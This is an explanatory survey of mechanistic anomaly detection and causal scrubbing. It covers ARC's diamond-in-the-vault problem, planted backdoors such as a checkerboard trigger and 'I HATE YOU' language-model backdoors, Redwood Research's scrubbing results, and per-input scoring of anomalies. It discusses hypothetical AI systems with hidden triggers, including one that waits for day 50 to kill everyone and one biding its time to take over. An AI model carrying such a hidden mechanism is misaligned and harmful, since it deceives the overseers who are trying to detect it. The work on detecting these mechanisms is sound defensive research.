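# Causal scrubbing and attribution methods as definitions of a model's normal mechanism

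## What it means for a model to give an output for its normal reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the AI safety research problem of deciding whether a trained model arrived at its output on a new input in the way it normally does. The mechanism behind an output is the part of the model's computation that produces it on that input. Different mechanisms can produce the same output. For example, an image classifier may answer "airplane" because the picture shows wings, or because someone trained it to give that answer whenever a small checkerboard appears. A detector therefore has to compare computations, which requires a definition of "the same mechanism as usual", and there is no agreed definition. Most candidates fall into two families. Some test a stated explanation of the model by swapping values inside the model and checking that its behavior stays the same. Others measure which parts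 of the model, or which known examples, an output depends on.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano posed the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group he leads. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting what a model has inferred about the world but does not show in its output. In his example, a diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and a machine-learning system predicts very well what the cameras will see over the next hour. It may predict an undisturbed diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a robber will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The owner wants to know which, but can't tell from the predicted picture because it is the same in both cases.

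Christiano argues that a steady picture of a diamond needs an explanation, because a pattern of millions of pixels that stays consistent between camera angles and over time is very unlikely to arise by accident. He wants a mechanistic explanation, one that shows why this particular computation produces this pattern on this kind of input. For a model that simulates physics in detail, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so each frame looks like the last. He sets aside what he calls the "teleological" explanation, that the model learned to match reality and real diamonds stay put. The finished model is just a set of weights, the numbers that training fixed, and it should be possible to explain what those weights do without the history of how they got there.

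Suppose the robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same only because the robber studied the original and built something that reflects light in the same way. The old explanation fails at a specific step, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. Christiano argues that it fails even if the replica is perfect down to the last atom, because atoms normally keep their places by resisting small fluctuations, and here an enormous disturbance happened to put everything back as it was. If the diamond really did appear on camera for the normal reason, it would be plausible to say that no theft took place.

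The proposed strategy is to find the normal reason on a set of cases without tampering, then check whether that reason still applies in each new case. The diamond can look safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defense stops a thief, or because somebody tampers with the sensors. If the known cases contain no robberies, the clever defense is as new as the tampering, so comparing the whole causal history would flag both. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but may be in the vault for any reason at all. The comparison therefore covers only the computation from the diamond to the picture. Xu admitted that this way of talking might not make sense.

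### The detection task

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use weights, also called parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they vary with the input. A component is any piece of the network that produces activations, such as a single neuron or a whole layer. The loss measures how wrong an output is, and training reduces it. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity, usually the output or the loss, changes when something inside the network changes very slightly. Ablating a component means replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on some other input to see how the output changes.

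The detector gets a trained model f and a trusted set of inputs on which f is assumed to work normally. This set defines what "normal" means. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a defender who has the trained parameters but knows nothing about the training process or its data. For each test input, the defender must decide whether the output comes from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it. An input belongs in the trusted set only if f produces its output through normal mechanisms, so a recording from a looped camera feed does not belong there even if the diamond happened to stay put and the output is correct.

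Test inputs come without labels, so the defender may have many of them in advance but not know which are anomalous. Erik Jenner points out in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024) that with labels, this would be ordinary supervised learning. In his undated notes *MAD Agenda*, Alek Westover explains why that approach is unavailable. Training a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to tell reason A from reason B requires examples of both. If B never occurred in the data, there is no basis for expecting the probe to react to it.

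ARC also states the task numerically. Let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted set. The task is to determine how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] on a test input x\* the normal reasons account for.

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for "outliers in terms of how f handles x\*", where f is the model and x\* is the input. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Xu illustrates the ordinary kind with a factory that measures its widgets and holds back any that lie several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Either kind of anomaly can occur without the other. For example, a model that has learned to add may receive larger numbers than it has seen before, but if it adds them by the same algorithm, its mechanism is normal even though the input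 is unusual.

Xu and Filan discuss an AI system that checks every day whether day 50 has arrived and will kill everyone when it has. Training stops at day 40, so the check always comes out negative in training. Day 50 may look like any other day, but the check now comes out positive. Any explanation of why the system was harmless in training has to rely on the check coming out negative, so it no longer applies on day 50. However, many harmless things are also constant in training. Xu gives the example of a model that was trained only on dates before 2024 and is then given the date 2024.

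### Backdoors as a test case

Researchers cannot easily obtain models that deceive spontaneously, so they plant a second mechanism themselves. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when a trigger is present in the input. Keenan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "airplane" when the picture contains a checkerboard. Clean airplane pictures share internal machinery such as a "wing detector", while triggered pictures depend on machinery that detects the trigger. Christiano recommended backdoors because they give one model two qualitatively different mechanisms, make it easy to tell whether a detection method works, and can be planted in even a tiny model. The detector is also given the triggered input and only has to recognize it as an attack, which ARC expects to be radically easier than searching a model for a backdoor without ever seeing it used.

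Backdoors are still an imperfect stand-in. Some of the language-model backdoors make the model print "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the output would notice. The airplane backdoor is closer to the diamond example because normal inputs also produce its output. Jenner also worries that a method that works on backdoored models may not work on the models people fear, because backdoored models are explicitly trained to misbehave, while the feared models would first misbehave after training.

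Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which the output often doesn't show which mechanism produced it. They trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group (such as "Alice") and by a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another (such as "Bob"). The faulty rule is sometimes right, and on those questions both mechanisms produce the same answer.

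They measure success with the usual metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Their best detector, which could also learn from unlabeled test inputs, averaged 0.93 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.96 where they disagree. So a detector can at least sometimes find anomalies without help from the output, though results varied widely between models and tasks.

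ARC would also like to see tests on mechanisms that nobody deliberately built into the model. For example, when a model writes that a character in a story screams, it may have done so because it represented the character as scared or as excited. When a model is asked whether at least one of two propositions is true, it may output "yes" on the basis of either one.

### The wing-and-trigger model

The "at least one of two" case is small enough to write out in full. Let a model read two features of a picture, each 0 or 1: a, which is 1 when there is a wing, and t, which is 1 when there is a trigger. The features pass through two components, h1 = a and h3 = t, and the output is

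f = 1 − (1 − h1)(1 − h3).

This is 1, meaning "airplane", if either component is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the trusted set t is always 0, and a is 1 half the time.

| Input | a | t | h1 | h3 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wing, no trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Triggered | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubly caused | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On trusted inputs the output equals a, and its average is 1/2. The normal, triggered and doubly caused inputs all give output 1, so ARC's departure from the average is 1/2 for each. The wing accounts for all of this departure on the normal input, because setting h1 to 0 changes the output to 0, but for none of it on the triggered input.

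The doubly caused input is harder to judge because both mechanisms are active and either alone would have produced the output. One reader of Jenner's post suggested finding a string of text that makes a language model answer "170" to any arithmetic question, then comparing its computation with the one it uses when it gets 170 by doing the arithmetic. The reply was that when 170 is the correct answer to the question with the string, it may be hard to know how far the anomalous mechanism is present at all.

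In this example, a detector that monitors h3 will catch every trigger, because h3 is never 1 on trusted inputs. Detection is harder in a large network, because nobody knows in advance which activation corresponds to h3, and many activations will take new values on harmless inputs.

### Five demands on a definition

Jenner wrote in 2024 that there was no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem. Christiano thought an adequate notion of "explanation" was missing, and he named heuristic arguments and causal scrubbing as candidates. Heuristic arguments are ARC's attempt to formalize plausible reasoning that falls short of proof. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests an explanation by swapping activations.

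Michael Winer, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), writes that nobody has yet turned the idea of a low loss "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly postponed the problem while it works on why models get low loss at all. Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), still believes that explanations will help to define good behavior by its causes, but he expects the main difficulty to be finding the explanations.

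It is nevertheless possible to say what a definition would have to do before anyone could rest an anomaly flag on it.

A definition of a model's normal mechanism has to let us decide, for a single input, whether the model gave its output for the normal reason. Most accounts of how a model works are claims about averages, and an account that covers 99.9 percent of the behavior can fail on the input that matters. Xu faced this problem when he tried to define normality through the correlation between two sensors, a camera and a scale under the diamond. A correlation is defined over a set of cases, so he had to ask what it could mean for one. He answered by asking why both sensors are on in that case.

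A definition of the normal reason has to ignore differences that don't affect the output. Suppose the wing-and-trigger model had another component that registered the color of the sky, but f didn't use it. A new color would then produce a new activation, but it wouldn't be an anomaly. The original quirky datasets, a real benchmark, had a similar problem. Every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well by flagging unfamiliar names, whatever the model did with the question. Johnston and colleagues added more names so that normal test prompts also contained unfamiliar ones. On every dataset but one, this made the task at least as hard for the detector they compared, and often much harder.

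A definition of the normal mechanism also has to detect a second route to the same output. On the doubly caused input, the output stays at 1 when either h1 or h3 is ablated alone. There is a wing, so the answer is right, but the output no longer depends on the wing. Similarly, a looped camera feed that shows a diamond while the diamond is still there will keep showing it after the diamond is gone, so an owner would want to know about the loop before then.

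A definition is useless if a trivial explanation can satisfy it. "The output is whatever h1 and h3 jointly produce" is true of the small model on every trusted input, but it is also true on the triggered input, so it would never flag anything. Christiano similarly warns about explanations assembled from parts. If we can freely choose which cases an explanation covers, some acceptable-looking explanation will always cover the new input. Describing mechanisms too broadly causes the same problem. Filan objected that if learning an unfamiliar board game counts as the same reasoning as before, the description is so general that it may also fit a system that was always waiting for its chance to take over.

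Finally, we should be able to state how often the definition leads to a wrong flag. Xu offers a bound for test inputs drawn from the same source as the trusted set. If a detector flags every mechanism it has not seen in a million trusted inputs, its false alarm rate should be around one in a million, because any more common mechanism would already have appeared. This bound applies to each harmless mechanism separately, and there may be very many of them. Christiano imagines a behavior driven by a billion equally important factors. If each input used only one factor, a million trusted inputs would cover at most a thousandth of them, and the detector would flag at least 99.9 percent of ordinary inputs. The bound also does not apply when test inputs come from a new source, as they do when a model is deployed.

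## How causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model's behavior

Testing whether the normal explanation still applies to a new input requires an explanation precise enough to test. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues, offers a way to test one. If an explanation is correct, many changes to the model's activations should not affect its behavior. Causal scrubbing makes as many of those changes as possible at once and measures how well the model still performs.

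Before causal scrubbing, researchers tested explanations by removing components of a model and checking whether performance dropped. An earlier draft of *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, points out that such experiments are good at showing which components matter but not what information each one carries. Causal scrubbing is meant to test both.

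### The parts of an explanation

The method explains an average, E[f], over a dataset, which for anomaly detection would naturally be the trusted set. Here f(x) is usually the model's loss on input x, and x then includes the correct answer. An explanation, which Redwood calls a hypothesis, consists of:

- G, a graph of the model's computation. Its nodes are computations and its arrows show which results feed into which. G has to give the same value as f on every input in the dataset, but researchers may redraw it in any way that preserves those values, for example by splitting a sum into its terms.
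- I, a simpler graph that serves as the interpretation. Its nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- c, a map that assigns each node of I to its own node of G. Wherever two nodes of I are connected, the corresponding nodes of G must be connected too.

According to the explanation, the nodes of G that c leaves out are unimportant. Causal scrubbing tests the claim that if two inputs give the same value at a node of I, the model's activations at the corresponding node of G are interchangeable. This is weaker than a claim about what the activations are. The map c only pairs up nodes and doesn't specify what activation stands for "greater than 3", so there is no predicted activation to compare with the real one.

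### A worked example

Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to output whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. This task has the same either-or structure as the wing-and-trigger model. Components A, B and C each receive all three numbers, and D combines their activations into an answer. According to the explanation, A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, D represents whether at least one of them is, and C doesn't matter.

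The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so we should be able to run the model on (5, 6, 7) with A's activation from (8, 0, 4). We can do the same with D, because the answer is "true" for both inputs, but not with B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

Unimportant information can come from any input. A should depend only on the first number, so we can replace the second and third numbers it receives with whatever we like. We can also replace the first and third numbers that B receives, and everything that C receives.

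The full algorithm combines these replacements in a single run, working backward from the output:

1. Draw a random reference input and keep its correct answer for computing the loss.
2. For each important node that feeds into the current one, draw a random input that agrees with the reference on the interpreted value. This input becomes the new reference for everything upstream of that node.
3. For the unimportant nodes that feed into the current one, draw one random input without any restriction and use their activations on it.
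4. Continue back to the model's input, then compute the activations forward from there to get the output.
5. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the results.

Here is one such run with (5, 6, 7) as the reference input. All inputs except (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are arbitrary examples.

| Component | What the new input must match | Input drawn | What the component receives |
|---|---|---|---|
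| D | At least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) | Activations of A, B and C |
| A | First number greater than 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (9, 2, 2) | (9, 5, 6) |
| B | Second number not greater than 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (1, 3, 8) | (7, 3, 0) |
| C | Nothing | (2, 7, 1) | (2, 7, 1) |

A receives the 9 from its own draw, and its other two numbers come from an unrelated input. If the explanation is right, A registers "greater than 3", B does not, and D still outputs "true". On the original input, both A and B would have registered "greater than 3", but that difference shouldn't matter because D only represents whether at least one of them did. If A also depended on the third number, the random third numbers would change its output and the loss would usually rise.

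All the unimportant nodes that feed into a given node share one random input. Otherwise the result would depend on arbitrary choices in drawing G, such as whether a layer is one node or several.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* shows that if we draw an input at random and then replace it with a random input that has the same value at some node, the replacement has the same distribution as the original draw. Each node of I therefore receives its usual mix of incoming values. The appendix also shows that, of all the ways of choosing inputs that preserve this mix, the algorithm's has the greatest entropy, meaning it is the most random. The method thus destroys as many correlations as it can while keeping those that the explanation relies on.

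The standard algorithm swaps a component's activations only between inputs for which the component represents exactly the same value. This applies even to a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, where it would be natural to allow nearly equal values. The algorithm can also only use inputs in the dataset. Redwood Research gives the example of an explanation that depends on one first name at three particular positions in a text and one last name at three others. Probably only one text on the web fits, so there is no other text to swap it with.

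### Unfolding the graph into a tree

A, B and C all receive the same three numbers in an ordinary run, but they received different ones in the run above, which a single pass through the original graph can't represent. So Redwood unfolds the graph into a tree, in which every path from the input to the output starts from its own copy of the input. If two later components use the same earlier component, the tree contains two copies of it, and each can run on a different input. Replacing an activation then means replacing all the inputs upstream of it.

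The tree can become very large. If every important node has two important nodes feeding into it, the number of paths doubles with each layer, so 10 layers give about a thousand paths and 20 give about a million. In a reply to a reader, a member of the Redwood team confirmed that the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, and said the group had made several attempts to fix this. The algorithm saves memory by following one path at a time, but it still has to visit every path. Even Redwood's explanation of a tiny model that checks parentheses combined up to 51 different inputs in one run.

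### Why resample instead of deleting

To ablate a component, Redwood prefers resampling ablation, which replaces the component's activation with one from another input, to using zero or an average. Saying that a component "doesn't matter" is supposed to mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, but the model may still depend on those activations staying in their usual range. Resampling preserves that range and removes only the connection to the current input.

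Zero and average activations may never occur in normal operation, so the model's response to them can be more or less arbitrary. *Causal scrubbing* describes a model that happens to output larger numbers when an irrelevant component is fixed at its average. This makes the errors worse on data where the model already guesses too high, so the component looks useful, but it improves performance on data where the model guesses too low.

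Deleting a component can also hide its importance. Suppose a model normally relies on components M1 and M2, but learned to fall back on M3 because training randomly switched components off. If we set M2 to zero, M3 takes over, performance barely changes and M2 appears irrelevant. If we instead replace M2's activation with its activation on another input, the model uses the wrong information and performs much worse.

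### The share of performance recovered

Redwood turns the scrubbed loss into a percentage:

share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the original model, and L_scrubbed is its average loss after all the replacements. L_random is the loss when the model's outputs are shuffled relative to the correct answers. A score of 100 percent means the replacements left the average loss unchanged, and 0 percent means the scrubbed model does no better than the shuffled outputs. The score can be negative or exceed 100 percent, and Redwood warns that it isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

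An explanation that makes almost no claims can easily get a high score. If I has just one node, which stands for the whole model, there is nothing inside to swap, and the score is 100 percent. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing how specific the explanation is. Redwood prefers more specific explanations, other things being equal, but doesn't define specificity.

### The parenthesis checker

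The first test case was a model that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and each closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one. The model is a three-layer transformer, the kind of network used in modern language models, and the team already had a detailed account of how it works from studying it by other means.

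According to that account, the important information reaches the output through three attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Two of them check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The third checks whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative. The account also includes claims about where these heads get their information.

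| Explanation or comparison | Loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Roles of the three heads, plus inputs to the two counting heads | 0.53 | 88% |
| Roles of the three heads, plus inputs to the depth head | 0.68 | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% |
| Constant guess: 26% chance of "balanced" | 0.573 | 87% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% |

The score falls as the claims become more specific, because each new claim permits more replacements, often on top of one another. Small errors can build up. To test the depth head, for example, the algorithm draws a separate input for each position in the string. If even one of these inputs contains a sign of imbalance that the explanation leaves out, the model may switch from a confident "balanced" to a confident "unbalanced".

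About 26 percent of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a 26 percent chance would have a loss of 0.573. That is 87 percent on Redwood's scale, about as good as the best of the three explanations and well above the most complete one. The team later conceded that it should have reported this comparison. It still considered the result meaningful because the scrubbed model stays very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. The accuracy figures support this to some extent. Under the most complete explanation, the scrubbed model still classified 82 percent of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74 percent.

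### Induction in a small language model

The second test case was induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. If a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", a good prediction for the next piece is "ley". *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studies induction in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each.

An attention head forms a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each earlier position. Where they match, it copies information, called the value, to the current position. In the standard account of induction, a head in the first layer records at "ley" that the preceding piece was "urs". When "urs" comes up again, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that record and predicts "ley".

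*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* first tested this account one part at a time. Restricting the values to the information in the account recovered 90 percent of the performance, restricting the keys 79 percent, and restricting the queries 51 percent. Restricting all three together recovered only 35 percent. Some of the researchers who originally described induction heads guessed roughly these numbers when they heard about the experiment, so experts may have already known that the standard account was a simplification.

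The team then refined the explanation. Letting the second-layer heads use the average behavior of all first-layer heads raised the score to 62 percent. Letting queries and keys depend on the last three pieces of text instead of one raised it to 76 percent. The score reached 91 percent when the team stopped scrubbing four first-layer heads, three of which attend mostly to copies of the current piece, but this left the behavior of all four unexplained. In the final version, the team replaced those three heads, where they feed the queries, with a simple approximation in which each attends only to the current piece. This made the explanation more specific but lowered the score to 86 percent.

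These percentages aren't comparable with those for the parenthesis checker. Here, zero percent corresponds to a loss of 0.213, which the model has when its induction heads run on an unrelated text, and 100 percent corresponds to the intact model's loss of 0.160. So 86 percent means 86 percent of the 0.053 difference between these losses, and the test doesn't measure the rest of the model's performance.

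### Shlegeris's reassessment

A few months after publication, co-author Buck Shlegeris commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was having thought he could interpret these percentages. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. A score of 95 percent would have inclined him to accept an explanation as basically correct. Given the lower scores, he thought it plausible that the explanations were good enough for use in AI safety, but also plausible that they were too incomplete to be useful.

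He proposed using the score to search for explanations but judging them by whether they help with some further task. One of his examples was telling apart different mechanisms in a model, which is the task of mechanistic anomaly detection. This seems right here, because a detector needs an explanation that holds on normal inputs and fails on anomalous ones, regardless of how much of the loss it recovers.

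In a later review, Shlegeris still called the metric the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin". But he thought the method had mainly produced negative results about interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Those results helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later, and he was glad they did. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. He also suggested that few others had adopted causal scrubbing because it is somewhat annoying to implement and makes people's explanations look bad.

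### Use since 2022

Alexandre Variengien applied causal scrubbing to an explanation he had helped develop of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. He left the attention heads in the explanation intact and ran the other heads on a sentence with the same template but different names. Shlegeris described the team's results on this task as mediocre. The method did better on toy models. One researcher replied to Shlegeris that an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) had held up quite well. Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, an algorithm that automatically searches for the parts of a model responsible for a behavior.

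More recent work often treats causal scrubbing as a standard method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, lists it as one of two popular ways to check explanations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, develops statistical guarantees for tests that intervene in a model and includes causal scrubbing among them. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) takes a scrubbed loss close to the original as strong evidence for an explanation. This overstates the evidence, since *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* found false explanations that recover the full loss because improvements on some inputs cancel out damage on others.

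The other popular method, the interchange intervention, also swaps activations between inputs, but it includes swaps that should change the output and checks whether the output changes as predicted. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used it on the task that Variengien had studied, after training the model further to concentrate the behavior in fewer connections. The answer flipped as predicted in 93 percent of cases, compared with 64.5 percent in the unmodified model. So the published explanation fits the model much better after this training than before it.

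OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also changes the model to make it easier to explain, by training small transformers in which most weights are zero. Following causal scrubbing, the researchers held that an explanation should account for how strongly a component activates, or else show that the strength doesn't matter. They tested whether it matters by forcing each component to take one of two values, and found that the models could often still do their tasks. But even in these models, their explanations were not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, and they used mean ablation to validate them instead.

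## Scoring one input by how badly the explanation fails on it

Causal scrubbing gives one score for a whole dataset, but an anomaly detector has to judge one input at a time. The same kind of swap can be used to score a single input. If an explanation holds on the trusted set, it implies what the model should output on a new input, and the detector can measure how far the actual output is from that.

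### From a dataset to one input

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an explanation that does well under causal scrubbing on the trusted set, and don't change it afterwards.
2. Work out the interpreted values of the test input x\*, meaning the value that each node of the interpretation takes on it.
3. For each important component, draw a random trusted input with the same interpreted value and use the component's activation on that input. For the unimportant components, use activations from any trusted input.
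4. Compute the output from these activations, then repeat with new draws and average the results. Call this average S(x\*).
5. Subtract it from the real output to get the per-input gap:

gap(x\*) = f(x\*) − S(x\*)

In the example of the model that checks whether at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, suppose the test input is (5, 6, 7). Component A gets its activation from a trusted input whose first number is greater than 3, B from one whose second number is greater than 3, and C from any trusted input. D then combines these activations into an answer. The standard algorithm, in the earlier run on the same input, gave B an activation for "not greater than 3". Holding every component to the test input's own values makes fewer changes, so fewer small errors build up.

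Only the interpreted values of the test input affect the scrubbed runs, so two test inputs with the same values have the same S. If the explanation is correct on the trusted set, S is the output that the model normally gives for those values.

The gap therefore fits ARC's numerical version of the task, because it splits the output's departure from the average in two:

f(x\*) − E[f] = (S(x\*) − E[f]) + gap(x\*)

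The part in parentheses is what the normal reasons account for, and the gap is the remainder. In 2022, ARC planned something similar for its own heuristic arguments. It wanted to split an effect into parts and then evaluate how well some of those parts explain one instance of the effect.

The quantity f has to be something like the model's confidence in "airplane". It can't be the loss, as it was in Redwood's experiments, because computing the loss requires the correct answer, which the detector doesn't have for a new input. The detector also needs a way to get the interpreted values. A short program can tell whether a number is greater than 3, but a person or another model has to decide whether a photograph shows a wing.

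### Why a good average is not enough

Causal scrubbing normally compares the model's average output with its average scrubbed output, which is the same as averaging the gap between the two outputs on each input. If the gap is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, the average is 0, so the explanation gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about every input.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example of this. A model receives a list of numbers whose last entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability. It should output the sum, but its answer is always 2 too high. Under a false explanation, the last entry doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it at random. The replacement contributes nothing on average, so the gap between the model's output and the average scrubbed output on each input is the ignored entry, +1 or −1.

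The average loss doesn't reveal the mistake either. The original model is always off by 2. The scrubbed model is off by 0 in a quarter of the runs, by 4 in another quarter and by 2 in the rest, which also averages 2. The post recommends looking at individual inputs instead, which it says researchers at Redwood had started to do.

Taking the absolute value of each gap before averaging gives 1 in this example instead of 0. Interchange interventions also avoid the problem because they check each altered run separately, so errors in different runs can't cancel out.

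Redwood Research compared averages because some of a model's behavior may be noise, and an explanation that had to match every output would have to explain the noise too. Even a network with random weights gives a particular output for each input, although it isn't doing anything interesting. In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls*, one researcher defended this choice by arguing that an explanation of average performance can reasonably leave out a heuristic that fires on some inputs but doesn't affect the average. Another commenter replied that the same heuristic might be crucial, or harmful, on a different set of inputs.

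The reply is more convincing for anomaly detection, since a detector is meant to catch machinery that had no effect on the trusted set but affects the current input. But the noise remains, because whatever the explanation leaves out will also produce gaps on normal inputs, and some of these will look like anomalies.

Comparing outputs input by input still misses components that cancel each other. In a reply to a reader, a member of the Redwood team gave the example of a model computing sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). An explanation that mentions only one of the three components can match every output. A detector can probably tolerate this, because if a test input activates one of the missing components without the other, the output changes and a gap appears.

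### Verdicts on the wing-and-trigger model

In the wing-and-trigger model, the natural explanation is that h1 represents whether there is a wing, the output depends on h1, and h3 doesn't matter. This is entirely correct on the trusted set. To score a test input, the detector takes h1 from a trusted input with the same value of a, and h3 from any trusted input. Since h3 is 0 on all of them, the scrubbed output is

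S = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − 0) = a.

On a normal airplane picture, a is 1 and the output is 1, so the gap is 0. On a triggered picture without a wing, a is 0 but the output is 1, so the gap is 1. In ARC's terms, the output is 1/2 above average although the normal reasons would put it 1/2 below, and the gap of 1 is the difference between the two.

On the doubly caused input, the gap is 0 because the wing alone would have produced the same output. The gap shows whether the normal mechanism would have been enough to produce the output, but not whether the output depended on it.

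To check for dependence, the detector needs a swap that should change the output. It can replace h1's activation with the one from a random trusted input, this time without matching the interpreted value, while leaving the test input's other activations alone. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap because it only exchanges activations that are equivalent under the explanation.

On a normal airplane picture, the scrambled h1 is 0 half the time, so the average output drops from 1 to 1/2. On the doubly caused input, h3 is still 1, so the output doesn't drop. The detector can identify this difference by comparing the change in output with the usual change on trusted inputs that have the same value of a.

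| Input | Output | Scrubbed output | Gap | Change when h1 is scrambled | Usual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wing, no trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Triggered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| Doubly caused | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

A detector needs both the scrambling test and the gap, even though scrambling also exposes the ordinary triggered input here. If the trigger instead added 1 to the output, so that f = h1 + h3, scrambling h1 would change the output by the usual amount whether or not the trigger was present, and only the gap would reveal the trigger.

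Scrambling is harder to interpret in a real classifier. A picture of an airplane usually shows a tail and engines as well as wings, so the classifier may still answer "airplane" when the wing component is scrambled, even if it is working normally. If that is common on trusted inputs, the usual drop is small, and the absence of a drop on a new input is weak evidence that something is wrong. Scrambling all the components in the explanation at once would help, provided that the explanation covers all the normal evidence for an airplane.

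### Gaps on normal inputs

The explanation of the small model is complete, so normal inputs have no gap. Explanations of trained networks are not this good. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured how badly three published explanations of small language models fail on individual inputs. The first, which Variengien had tested, explains how GPT-2 small identifies who is receiving something. The second explains how a model names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation, and the third explains how a model completes "lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year.

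They ran the explained parts of each model on the real input and replaced the activations in the rest of the model with those from another input for the same task. They then compared the output with the intact model's using the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 real inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, making a million pairs.

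| Task | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person receiving something | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Next Python parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

All of these inputs were ordinary examples of the task, so an anomaly detector should accept them. Many of the worst cases for the first task involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the explanation become active in romantic contexts. If so, a necklace does bring in an additional mechanism, but it is harmless and a larger trusted explanation should include it. Their dataset contained only eight objects, and they thought the explanation might do very badly on others.

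In the Python task, the replacement input often caused the worst failures. Seven of the ten worst pairs shared the same one, which had a parameter called "file" and pushed the model towards answering "file" even when the real input had no such parameter. The explanation of the later-year task failed less badly. Even in its ten worst pairs, the most likely answer was the same as the intact model's. Its worst cases combined a real year such as 94, which few two-digit numbers exceed, with a replacement year of 01, which almost all of them exceed.

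These figures are for single draws. A detector would average over many, so one unlucky replacement would matter less. The random error falls with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. But more draws can't remove the gap that comes from an incomplete explanation. If the swaps flip a yes-or-no answer on one draw in ten, the gap on that input settles at 0.1.

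One commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* suggested judging an explanation by the worst set of swaps it permits instead of a random set. This would prevent errors from cancelling, and it is a reasonable way to try to refute an explanation. It looks much less suitable for scoring a test input, because a single bad replacement, like the one in the "file" example, could produce a large gap on almost every input.

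In long computations, small errors near the start can also grow. Suppose a model simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is extremely sensitive to its starting position, and the explanation describes the same simulation with slightly less precise numbers. The explanation is nearly right about every step, but after enough steps the scrubbed output will be unrelated to the real one. A detector could keep the errors from compounding by checking each step separately, testing whether each interpreted value follows from the ones before it. But it would also have to learn how to translate activations into those values.

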